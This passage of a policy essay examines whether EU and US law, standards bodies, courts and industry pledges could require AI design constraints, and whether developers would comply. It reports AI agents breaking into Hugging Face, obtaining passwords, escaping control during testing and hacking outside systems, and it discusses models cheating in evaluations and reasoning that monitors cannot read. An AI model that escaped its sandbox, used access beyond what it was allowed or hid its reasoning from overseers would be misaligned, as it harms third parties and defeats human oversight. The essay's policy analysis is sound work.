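One EU rule that does depend on how a system is built took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick explains that the ban covers systems designed to produce such material and any other system from which such output is foreseeable and reproducible, unless that system has reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards.

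This is close to a performance standard. A developer could filter the training data, block certain requests or check each image before showing it, and an inspector could test the result by trying to produce the forbidden images. So lawmakers can prohibit one specified harm and let developers choose how to prevent it. Illegal images are an easier subject than loss of control, though, because an inspector can recognise them and safely test for them.

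### The most capable general models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk have had to assess and mitigate that risk since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can request access to a model, require mitigations, fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover, or have the model withdrawn.

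The Act leaves the choice of mitigations open. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in some of the detail in its safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted as independent experts for the Commission. The Code is voluntary, but most of the relevant companies have signed it.

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable tiers of capability for the main risks and explain which risks it considers acceptable. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the risks meet those criteria with a safety margin. Each company in effect sets its own ceiling. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes a cycle in which companies assess risks, compare them with limits set beforehand, and add mitigations until the risks fall within those limits.

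The Code's list of possible mitigations includes design features such as filtering training data, techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", and emerging methods for making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent. Bengio chaired one of the working groups, which may explain why guaranteed safety is on the list. The Code offers these as examples and requires that mitigations be "appropriate", so a company that uses none of the three can comply if its other measures are good enough.

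The examples could carry more weight over time, because the Code's introduction accepts that appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art. If every other leading developer filtered its data, one that did not would have to explain why. The Code also requires mitigations to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. A filter that is easy to undo might therefore be adequate for a model kept on the company's own servers but not for one that anybody can download.

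The Code generally requires companies to let independent evaluators see a model's chains of thought "if available", but it doesn't require companies to keep a model's reasoning readable. A company that moved to latent reasoning would have less to show evaluators and would still meet this requirement.

Before release, each company must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's architecture, its training and the limitations of its safeguards. One limitation the Code mentions is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify, which is similar to what OpenAI found when it penalised bad thoughts. The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office has the right to ask for more, which is important because if a model cheated in 1% of runs, five samples would include a cheating run only about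 5% of the time.

Some of the most detailed official guidance so far is about how companies organise their risk management. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, is devoted to one of the Code's commitments. It explains how a company should divide four responsibilities (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance) and includes a checklist.

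The Commission may still influence how models are designed through enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If the AI Office concluded that a model's unreadable reasoning made its risks unacceptable, it could demand a remedy under existing law, though this would be slower and less predictable for developers than a published rule.

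### Late European standards

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, so their committees may decide much of what "technically feasible" means in practice.

The EU's standards for high-risk AI are well behind schedule. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the delay was one reason for the Omnibus.

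The first standard to arrive, EN 18286, sets requirements for a quality management system, the procedures by which a company controls its own work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EVS, the Estonian standards body, connects it mainly with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management, so it does little to clarify the design duty in Article 9. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), which may clarify that duty further, went out to national standards bodies for comment in May.

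Outsiders have trouble following this work. On 27 November the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, called for more openness in how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to the Code instead, but the Code carries no presumption of compliance, so a company that follows it fully could still breach the Act.

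### Three American states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* finds that all three laws share core requirements for transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that their definitions and means of enforcement are nearly identical. OpenAI supports matching state laws as a route to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

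None of these duties prescribes a design, but SB 53 is unusual in requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The company decides most of the content and is then legally bound by it. If a company promised in its framework never to give a scoring program access to a model's reasoning, California could treat breaking that promise as a violation of the law. The drawback is that a company's lawyers will advise it to promise as little as possible.

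Illinois's AI safety act adds an outside check by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year to review their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the act's duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The bill that lawmakers passed gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people may be in imminent danger (Developments Today, *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

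The laws may also not cover some of the models people worry about. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. By McCandlish's account, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that. SB 53 would still cover Anthropic if it has trained even one larger model, but duties that apply to individual frontier models, such as publishing a report at release, might not apply to most of its products.

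### What companies have promised

SB 53 makes companies' safety frameworks enforceable, so their contents have legal consequences. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
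| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights (parameters) against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

In these elements, companies promise to assess how dangerous a model is and then apply safeguards, mostly of their own choosing, but they don't commit to any particular design feature. The promise to halt development comes closest to a design constraint, since it works like a limit on capabilities until the safeguards are ready. Meta, for example, says it will stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it can't mitigate the risk.

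The frameworks also focus more on misuse than on loss of control. In METR's list of the threats they cover, nearly all include weapons or hacking, but only those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI explicitly include misalignment or loss of control. Several others cover related abilities, such as automating AI research. Companies have since revised some of the frameworks, and the incidents of July 2026 gave them good reason to. Most of the design constraints that researchers propose are meant to prevent loss of control, so a framework that does not treat it as a threat is unlikely to include them.

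### Washington's unwritten criteria

The United States has no federal law that sets safety standards for frontier models. Days before the Illinois bill moved forward, President Trump cancelled a plan to give the federal government power to vet them, according to Developments Today. Yet *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that the administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria."

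If that is right, federal officials are using a stronger power than any of the three states has claimed. But a decision based on unspecified criteria is not a standard, because developers can't design a model to meet a requirement they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because of its design, its test results or something unrelated to safety.

ARI argues that the state laws do not guarantee adequate frameworks, and proposes federal minimum standards for them. Examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. The distinction is useful because a company can pass the first check by faithfully following a weak framework. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court.

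Even this plan includes little about design. It would cover a handful of companies and require each to explain how it tests for five kinds of risk, including loss of control, and at what point it would act. The regulator could add design features to the minimum standards later if the science supported them. In July, Crowell & Moring thought federal legislation was unlikely in the near term. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, so that forecast may be out of date.

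### Voluntary standards and agents

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by two international standards bodies, is a process standard that any organisation can adopt. It covers AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and risk assessments for AI. An outside body can certify a company against it, almost regardless of the model architecture the company uses. NIST's risk management framework, also from 2023, is voluntary and similarly general. In early 2026 NIST began work on standards for agents, emphasising security, identity and letting different companies' agents work together.

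Guidance on agents tends to address design more directly. Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, from January 2026, advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can access. The 2026 edition of *The Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has a companion report with ten principles for managing agents, based partly on what leading developers already do. The report lists three of them under design and development: least privilege, traceable identity and auditability.

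Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. It is a true design constraint, and it works whatever the agent's goals are. An agent that has no password for the payroll system can't simply log in and change salaries. An auditor can also inspect this easily by listing an agent's permissions and comparing them with its job. But a capable agent may find a password or break in, as OpenAI's agents did.

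The companion report lists interruptibility and legibility under operation and monitoring, so it presents them more as ways of running an agent than of building one. Bengio and colleagues find that some of the ten principles are easier to put into practice and have tools that work across different systems, while managing groups of agents is still a research problem. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. This supports making the better-understood principles compulsory, although their document is a non-binding statement of research priorities.

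In November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. Human oversight could become a design requirement if the text specified what a system must allow its overseers to do, as Article 14 does. The other subjects would probably lead to more process standards.

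### How many proposals are in binding law

| Proposal | Binding law | Voluntary texts |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor with no goals of its own | None | None |
| A limited objective | None | None |
| An agent that accepts shutdown | The EU's stop button, from December 2027, which leaves the agent's incentives alone | Interruptibility is one of Singapore's ten principles |
| Proof of safety before acting | None | An example in the EU Code |
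| Readable reasoning | None | An example in the EU Code, which also gives evaluators access to existing chains of thought |
| Filtering out dangerous knowledge | None, though filtering is one way to comply with the EU's image ban | An example in the EU Code |
| A capability ceiling | None; limits on computing power only decide whose models are covered | Limits that companies set for themselves |

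Only one of the seven proposals has a specific counterpart in binding law, and that counterpart covers the easier half of the problem. As of December 2026, these laws do not require any developer to adopt any of the seven.

Article 9 could change that, even though it mentions none of them. It requires companies to reduce risk through design as far as is technically feasible, which depends partly on what someone has already built. Once one company sells a high-risk system with a working design constraint, a regulator can ask its competitors why theirs lack it. The Code's references to the state of the art support a similar argument. Researchers who want their designs adopted therefore have a legal reason, as well as a scientific one, to build versions that work at full scale. So far, data filtering is the only one of the seven that developers of leading models are known to have used in roughly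 the form its advocates propose. Those developers are secretive about it, which would make it hard for a regulator to hold others to it.

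## Could courts require particular design features?

A court can find that a developer should have built its system differently even if no statute or official standard mentions the missing feature. In the United States, such a claim would usually rest on negligence or a defective product design. Both belong to tort law, which lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them. A company that loses pays damages, and its competitors learn what leaving out the same feature might cost them. Plaintiffs can also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, which is the most direct way for a judge to impose a design.

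### Reasonable care and industry custom

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm as a result. Courts often look at what other companies do to decide what is reasonable, but they don't have to accept common practice as reasonable.

The classic example is the T.J. Hooper case. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable, even though tug owners did not generally supply receivers. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

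*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains the T.J. Hooper ruling by the low cost of a radio receiver compared with the value of the lost cargo. It argues that voluntary standards, such as NIST's risk management framework, may already carry legal weight in America, because a court can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. NIST's framework probably carries little weight on design, because it is so general that a company could follow it carefully and still let its scoring program read a model's reasoning. A specific published standard would be more useful to a plaintiff, though after T.J. Hooper a company could not count on compliance as a complete defence.

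The same case weakens the defense that no leading developer has adopted a given constraint. But the tug owners could have bought a radio in a shop, and a plaintiff suing an AI company needs to point to a constraint that was similarly available.

### What a missing feature is worth

Hand later put the reasoning into a formula, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

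B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Juries rarely hear the formula, only an instruction about what a reasonably careful person would do, but lawyers argue about the same three quantities.

Suppose a safety feature would cost a developer $50 million and lower the chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million. That is twice the cost, so a developer who leaves the feature out is negligent under Hand's formula.

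The 0.1 figure is the weakest part of this calculation. The feature pays for itself only if it lowers the probability by at least 0.05 percentage points, and nobody can measure so small a change in the risk of a disaster that has never happened. If the plaintiff's expert estimates a reduction of 1 point and the company's expert estimates 0.001 points, the expected saving is either $1 billion, which is far more than the feature costs, or $1 million, which is far less.

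Someone planning ahead could average the two experts' estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right. A 5% chance that the plaintiff's expert is right brings the expected saving to about $51 million, so the feature is just worth buying. A jury, however, normally has to decide which account is more likely to be true, and the plaintiff has the burden of proof, so jurors who give the plaintiff's expert a 5% chance of being right should find for the company. Negligence law therefore works badly for precautions whose value depends on a small chance of preventing enormous harm.

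### Design defects, and whether an AI is a product

In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product was dangerous as designed, so every copy has the same fault. Many US states require the plaintiff to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design, which would have reduced the foreseeable risk without unacceptable expense or loss of usefulness. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Since a 1978 ruling by the state's Supreme Court, a plaintiff who shows that the design caused the injury can leave the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This could matter a good deal for AI, because several leading developers have their headquarters in California.

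First, though, the court has to accept that the AI is a product. Judges have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, not to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. The court held that the information in the book was not a product.

The best-known early ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025, in a lawsuit Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app. A federal judge in Florida let the product-liability claims go ahead, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The judge did not decide whether the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle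 in January 2026, before any appeals court could review the ruling.

If other courts adopt that distinction, it would be easier to apply to some design constraints than to others. The way a developer trained an agent to respond to a stop request looks like a feature of the app. A chatbot's bad advice looks more like the contents of the mushroom book. Data filtering is harder to classify because it is a design choice about which ideas a model contains.

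Product liability also generally covers only what a company sells or distributes. OpenAI was internally testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the victim of a similar incident would probably have to prove negligence.

A 2024 EU directive on product liability lists software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The EU considered a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

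### Which designs a plaintiff could point to today

Restrictions on an agent's access most closely resemble the tug's radio, which was cheap, commercially available and known to work. Developers can run dangerous tests on computers with no outside connection, give an agent only the passwords it needs, and put the off switch where the agent can't reach it. Engineers have used these methods for decades. If an agent escaped through a connection it never needed, its company would find it hard to argue that there was no alternative.

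Data filtering is a reasonable candidate for a required design feature in models that anyone can download. Several developers already do it, and O'Brien's experiments suggest that it places little burden on developers. A company sued over an attack would reply that filtering would not have stopped the attacker, who could have retrained the model or pasted the missing facts into the prompt. That defence is convincing if the attacker was a trained biologist, but less so if the attacker was a teenager who only asked the model questions.

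Readable reasoning could also qualify as an alternative design, at least in a suit against a company that gave it up. If a developer moved to an architecture that reasons without words, its previous model would be the alternative. The plaintiff would still have to show that a monitor would have spotted the model's harmful plan in the written reasoning and that somebody would have acted in time.

The remaining proposals are too untested for courts to require. Researchers have tested MONA and Thornley's shutdown training only in simple experiments, and LawZero has yet to demonstrate a working product. Proofs of safety are practical for some software but not for an agent that sends emails and spends money.

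Scientist AI and capability ceilings face another problem that more research won't solve. A company selling an agent could argue that a system that only makes predictions, or a much weaker agent, is not an alternative design for its product, and many judges would probably agree. In 1974 a federal appeals court reasoned similarly when it refused to judge a Volkswagen van by the crash protection of an ordinary car, because a van was a different kind of vehicle with different uses.

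Lawsuits may also discourage useful experiments. If a company tests a safety method, finds that it works and then leaves it out for commercial reasons, it has produced evidence against itself, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody run the test.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, which in law means harm to the health or enjoyment of the public rather than of one person.

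The nonprofits point to past incidents as well as future danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that AI agents acting without human control tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the plaintiffs also say they had to divert resources from other work. This matters because a private plaintiff can sue under California's unfair-competition law only after losing money or property, and the state's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation's spending to counter a threat to its mission can count as such a loss.

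California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later under the same law and the state's public-nuisance law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, deliberately left out safeguards it puts in its released models, and broke its own internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

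OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Under *T.J. Hooper*, that would be a weak answer in a negligence case. Bonta's claims have a different legal basis, but a judge might well reason similarly. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards since July and published detailed reports on the incident.

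Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and eight more states sued in October. No court is known to have ruled on the allegations in either suit. The plaintiffs are asking for very different court orders.

| Plaintiff | Order sought | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | No system more capable than the developer's best at the time of filing, and no AI that autonomously conducts or directs research into more capable ones | A capability ceiling |
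| California | Changes to OpenAI's practices, and the surrender of profits from those the state considers risky | Depends on the terms the court sets |
| Florida | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight | A process standard |
| Eight states | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values | A performance standard with no agreed test |

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two orders that the nonprofits want, one limiting "more capable" systems and one banning autonomous research. A company must be able to tell what an injunction forbids, and "more capable" is too vague for that. A new model might be better at mathematics but worse at hacking than the old one, so the judge would have to choose a measure of capability, and developers themselves disagree about which to use. The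 ban on autonomous research raises a similar question about how often a person must approve the AI's work. The orders would also bind only the five developers, so their Chinese competitors could continue.

The eight states' condition may be impossible to meet, because nobody has a reliable way to show that a model shares human values. Florida's request is the easiest to carry out, because a judge could appoint or approve an outside reviewer without understanding how to train a model. That request was still pending on 13 November, according to Claims Journal, but OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

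Bonta's suit seems the most likely to produce a design requirement, because it concerns an attack that happened and safeguards that OpenAI allegedly left out. A court could order the company to isolate dangerous tests from the internet without taking a view on superintelligence. The nonprofits are asking for much more, based on harm that has mostly not happened yet. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers urge caution about suing before a disaster happens.

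### Protection for certified developers

Some people would offer developers protection from liability in exchange for meeting a standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would have to meet a "heightened standard of care". In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's models could not sue the developer in tort.

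Ball wants several certifying bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and compliance checks, because he doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. These bodies would oversee the whole company, not just each model, so their rules could cover internal testing and research. The safeguards Ball wants to encourage include research on alignment and control, checks on training data, and resistance to jailbreaks. A certifier could turn any of these into a specific design rule and revise it within months, while a court has to wait for somebody to sue.

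The protection gives a company a reason to accept such rules. If a developer expects to pay $200 million a year in misuse claims, certification is worth buying for anything less. But once certified, the developer has less reason to go beyond the rules. Suppose a new filter would cost $10 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm. An uncertified developer would save money by installing it, while a certified one would save nothing until its certifier required the filter. The scheme therefore depends on how quickly certifiers update their rules.

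Competition between certifiers could make this worse, since developers pay for certification and may prefer the most lenient body. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, with the government overseeing the certifiers. The government would need enough expertise to recognise a lax certifier, but governments often involve private bodies partly because they lack expertise.

Kierans and colleagues also want to link certification to limits on liability, but they disagree with Ball about misuse. They think AI companies should be liable for misuse of their systems, just as operators of nuclear plants remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the plant's security was inadequate. This seems fairer to victims, because a person injured by a chatbot-assisted attack can seldom recover much from the attacker, and under Ball's scheme could not recover anything from a certified developer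 either.

Protection against misuse claims would not have helped OpenAI in July, because no customer had misused anything. A developer worried mainly about losing control of its own agents would therefore gain little by joining, even though most design constraints address that danger.

### When the harm is too large for damages

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. In the example of the $50 million feature, if the developer has $40 billion in assets and insurance, a $100 billion disaster would cost it only $40 billion. The feature therefore saves the company an expected 0.001 × $40 billion, or $40 million, which is less than the feature costs. The company would profit by leaving it out, although everyone together would be $50 million better off with it.

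More insurance may not be available. The nonprofits cite a share-sale filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can get. Kierans and colleagues say this ensures quick payment to victims but does nothing to limit the damage. The act's fund is roughly $16 billion, about a sixth of the loss in the example.

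Causation is another obstacle. Suppose that without the feature the chance of disaster was 0.3%, and with it the chance would have been 0.2%. The disaster happens. The probability that the feature would have prevented it is

(0.3 − 0.2) / 0.3 = 1/3

A civil plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant's failure more likely than not caused the harm. If the failure was leaving out a design feature, the plaintiff has to show that the feature would have removed more than half the risk. A plaintiff whose figures show a smaller reduction would normally lose, even if the jury accepted those figures and found the company negligent. This favours claims about constraints that eliminate a hazard, such as cutting off a network connection, over claims about constraints that make it somewhat less likely.

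In misuse cases, the harm also depends on a criminal's choice to act. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case because it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Loss-of-control cases are simpler in this respect, since the agent belongs to the developer and nobody else chose the harmful act.

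Congress could change some of these rules. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by senators to impose civil and criminal liability on makers and users of advanced AI. Criminal penalties could deter executives whose company could never pay for the damage, but causation would be even harder to prove because prosecutors must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt.

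Courts also judge a design after it has failed. Jurors who know that a disaster happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so they may condemn a choice that was sensible at the time. Courts are slow, too. The T.J. Hooper ruling came four years after the storm, but tugs still needed radios then. By contrast, a 2030 ruling about an agent built in 2026 might require a feature that no longer suits any system developers make.

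## Would developers comply, and could anyone check?

A developer that expects its rivals to ignore a safety rule has a reason to ignore it too, whether the rule comes from a legislature, a standards body or a court. Suppose two equally strong companies are deciding whether to adopt a costly design constraint. Each earns 10 points if neither has an advantage, and the constraint costs a company 2. A company without it takes 4 points of business from a rival that has it. Each unconstrained developer also creates a risk of disaster that costs both companies 3. (All the numbers are invented.)

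| | B adopts the constraint | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the constraint | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
| A drops it | A gets 11, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather keep the constraint and get 8 each than drop it and get 4 each. But A does better by dropping it if B keeps it (11 instead of 8) and also if B drops it (4 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both drop it and get 4.

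### What verification changes

Dropping the constraint gains a company 3 points whatever its rival does. If an inspector catches violations with probability d and the fine is F, cheating stops paying once

d × F > 3

A fine of 10 is enough if the inspector catches more than 30% of violations, while a fine of 4 requires more than 75%.

Inspection can help even without a fine if the companies expect to compete over many generations of models. Suppose A drops the constraint and B learns of it in time to drop it from its own next model. A gains 3 points once and then gets 4 instead of 8 in every later generation. This deters A only if B finds out quickly and A cares about the later generations. A company might disregard later generations if it thought that one generation's lead would let its AI build all the models that follow.

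A company may also keep the constraint without an inspector if it fears its own AI enough. Dropping the constraint saves the company 2 points and wins it 4 from its rival, so the company does better to keep it if the added risk would lose it more than 6 points.

### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, attributes the company's summer slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, then resumed part of the work. Altman still expected new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

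The new safeguards required ongoing monitoring, which OpenAI estimated takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI was also behind Anthropic commercially, with second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion compared with more than $11.5 billion.

So OpenAI gave something up, but its motives are hard to establish from outside. 刘 quotes sceptics who thought other companies might now blame safety for training runs that had simply gone badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for Astra was high. At about the same time, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, which suggests the company did not want to hold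 back alone for long.

The pause shows that OpenAI would accept some delay when the danger was recent, visible and partly its own doing. A company might act differently if customers loved a model and only the company's safety staff distrusted it.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He described three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach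 agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step matters most for design constraints, because outsiders can't detect many of them in the finished model. An evaluator who can read the training code can check whether a scoring program has access to the model's reasoning, and one who stays after an inspection can notice if somebody later changes the code.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that develops its own successors), and pacing in general. The essay also describes how restraint might spread without a law. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety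 practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice.

That incentive is real and would reduce the 4 points a company loses by adopting a constraint alone. But recruits and customers can reward only the practices they know about, and a company can advertise a constraint it has quietly dropped. Amodei's evidence also comes from only one company, which benefits from the story.

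Political scientist Dave Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that those supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company has no such power, so the plan's first step raises the chance of detection without adding a fine. Amodei partly answers this by calling on governments to make the step compulsory. Until they do, evaluators must rely mainly on publicity, and a company that dislikes the publicity can end the arrangement.

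### What METR could confirm at Anthropic

Suppose a company claims in a public report that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, and an embedded evaluator reviews the claim. The evaluator can test the models' capabilities and read internal records that the public report leaves out. If those records show that the company's monitoring is weaker than the report suggests, anyone relying on the report alone would have too favourable a view. This possibility is a strong reason to give reviewers inside access.

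Even with access, the evaluator could not establish that the models have no harmful aims. If the evaluator accepts the company's claim mainly because the models are too weak to do such harm, that reason will no longer hold as the models improve. The evaluator could more easily confirm that a developer follows a narrow design rule, such as the one about scoring programs, but that wouldn't prove that the model is safe.

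### OpenAI's plan for shared standards

OpenAI's plan begins with common measurements. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements, and for voluntary industry standards to start immediately (Lehane, 2026). The company also wanted compatible international rules on when developers should slow down or stop. It endorsed two California bills on who may check AI companies. One would designate independent organisations that assess risks, and the other would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

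OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* followed on 21 September. It proposed a mechanism to make national and international standards fit together, common measurements, and incident-reporting procedures. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead. The perplexity limits that OpenAI suggested in November could supply one of those measurements.

Common measurements would help Amodei's evaluators too. If one company counts an agent's attempt to escape its sandbox as an incident and another counts only a successful escape, readers can't tell from their reports which company is more careful. But neither plan specifies which design features developers should adopt, and a company could report every incident promptly while still training its models in the way that caused them.

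The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a possible self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. The AI body would at first lack powers that the brokers' organisation has. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join the brokers' organisation, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it.

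*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord at the end of September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. That would matter more than the accord's present wording because it could add a penalty, which the accord lacks.

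### Competition law and the advantage of incumbents

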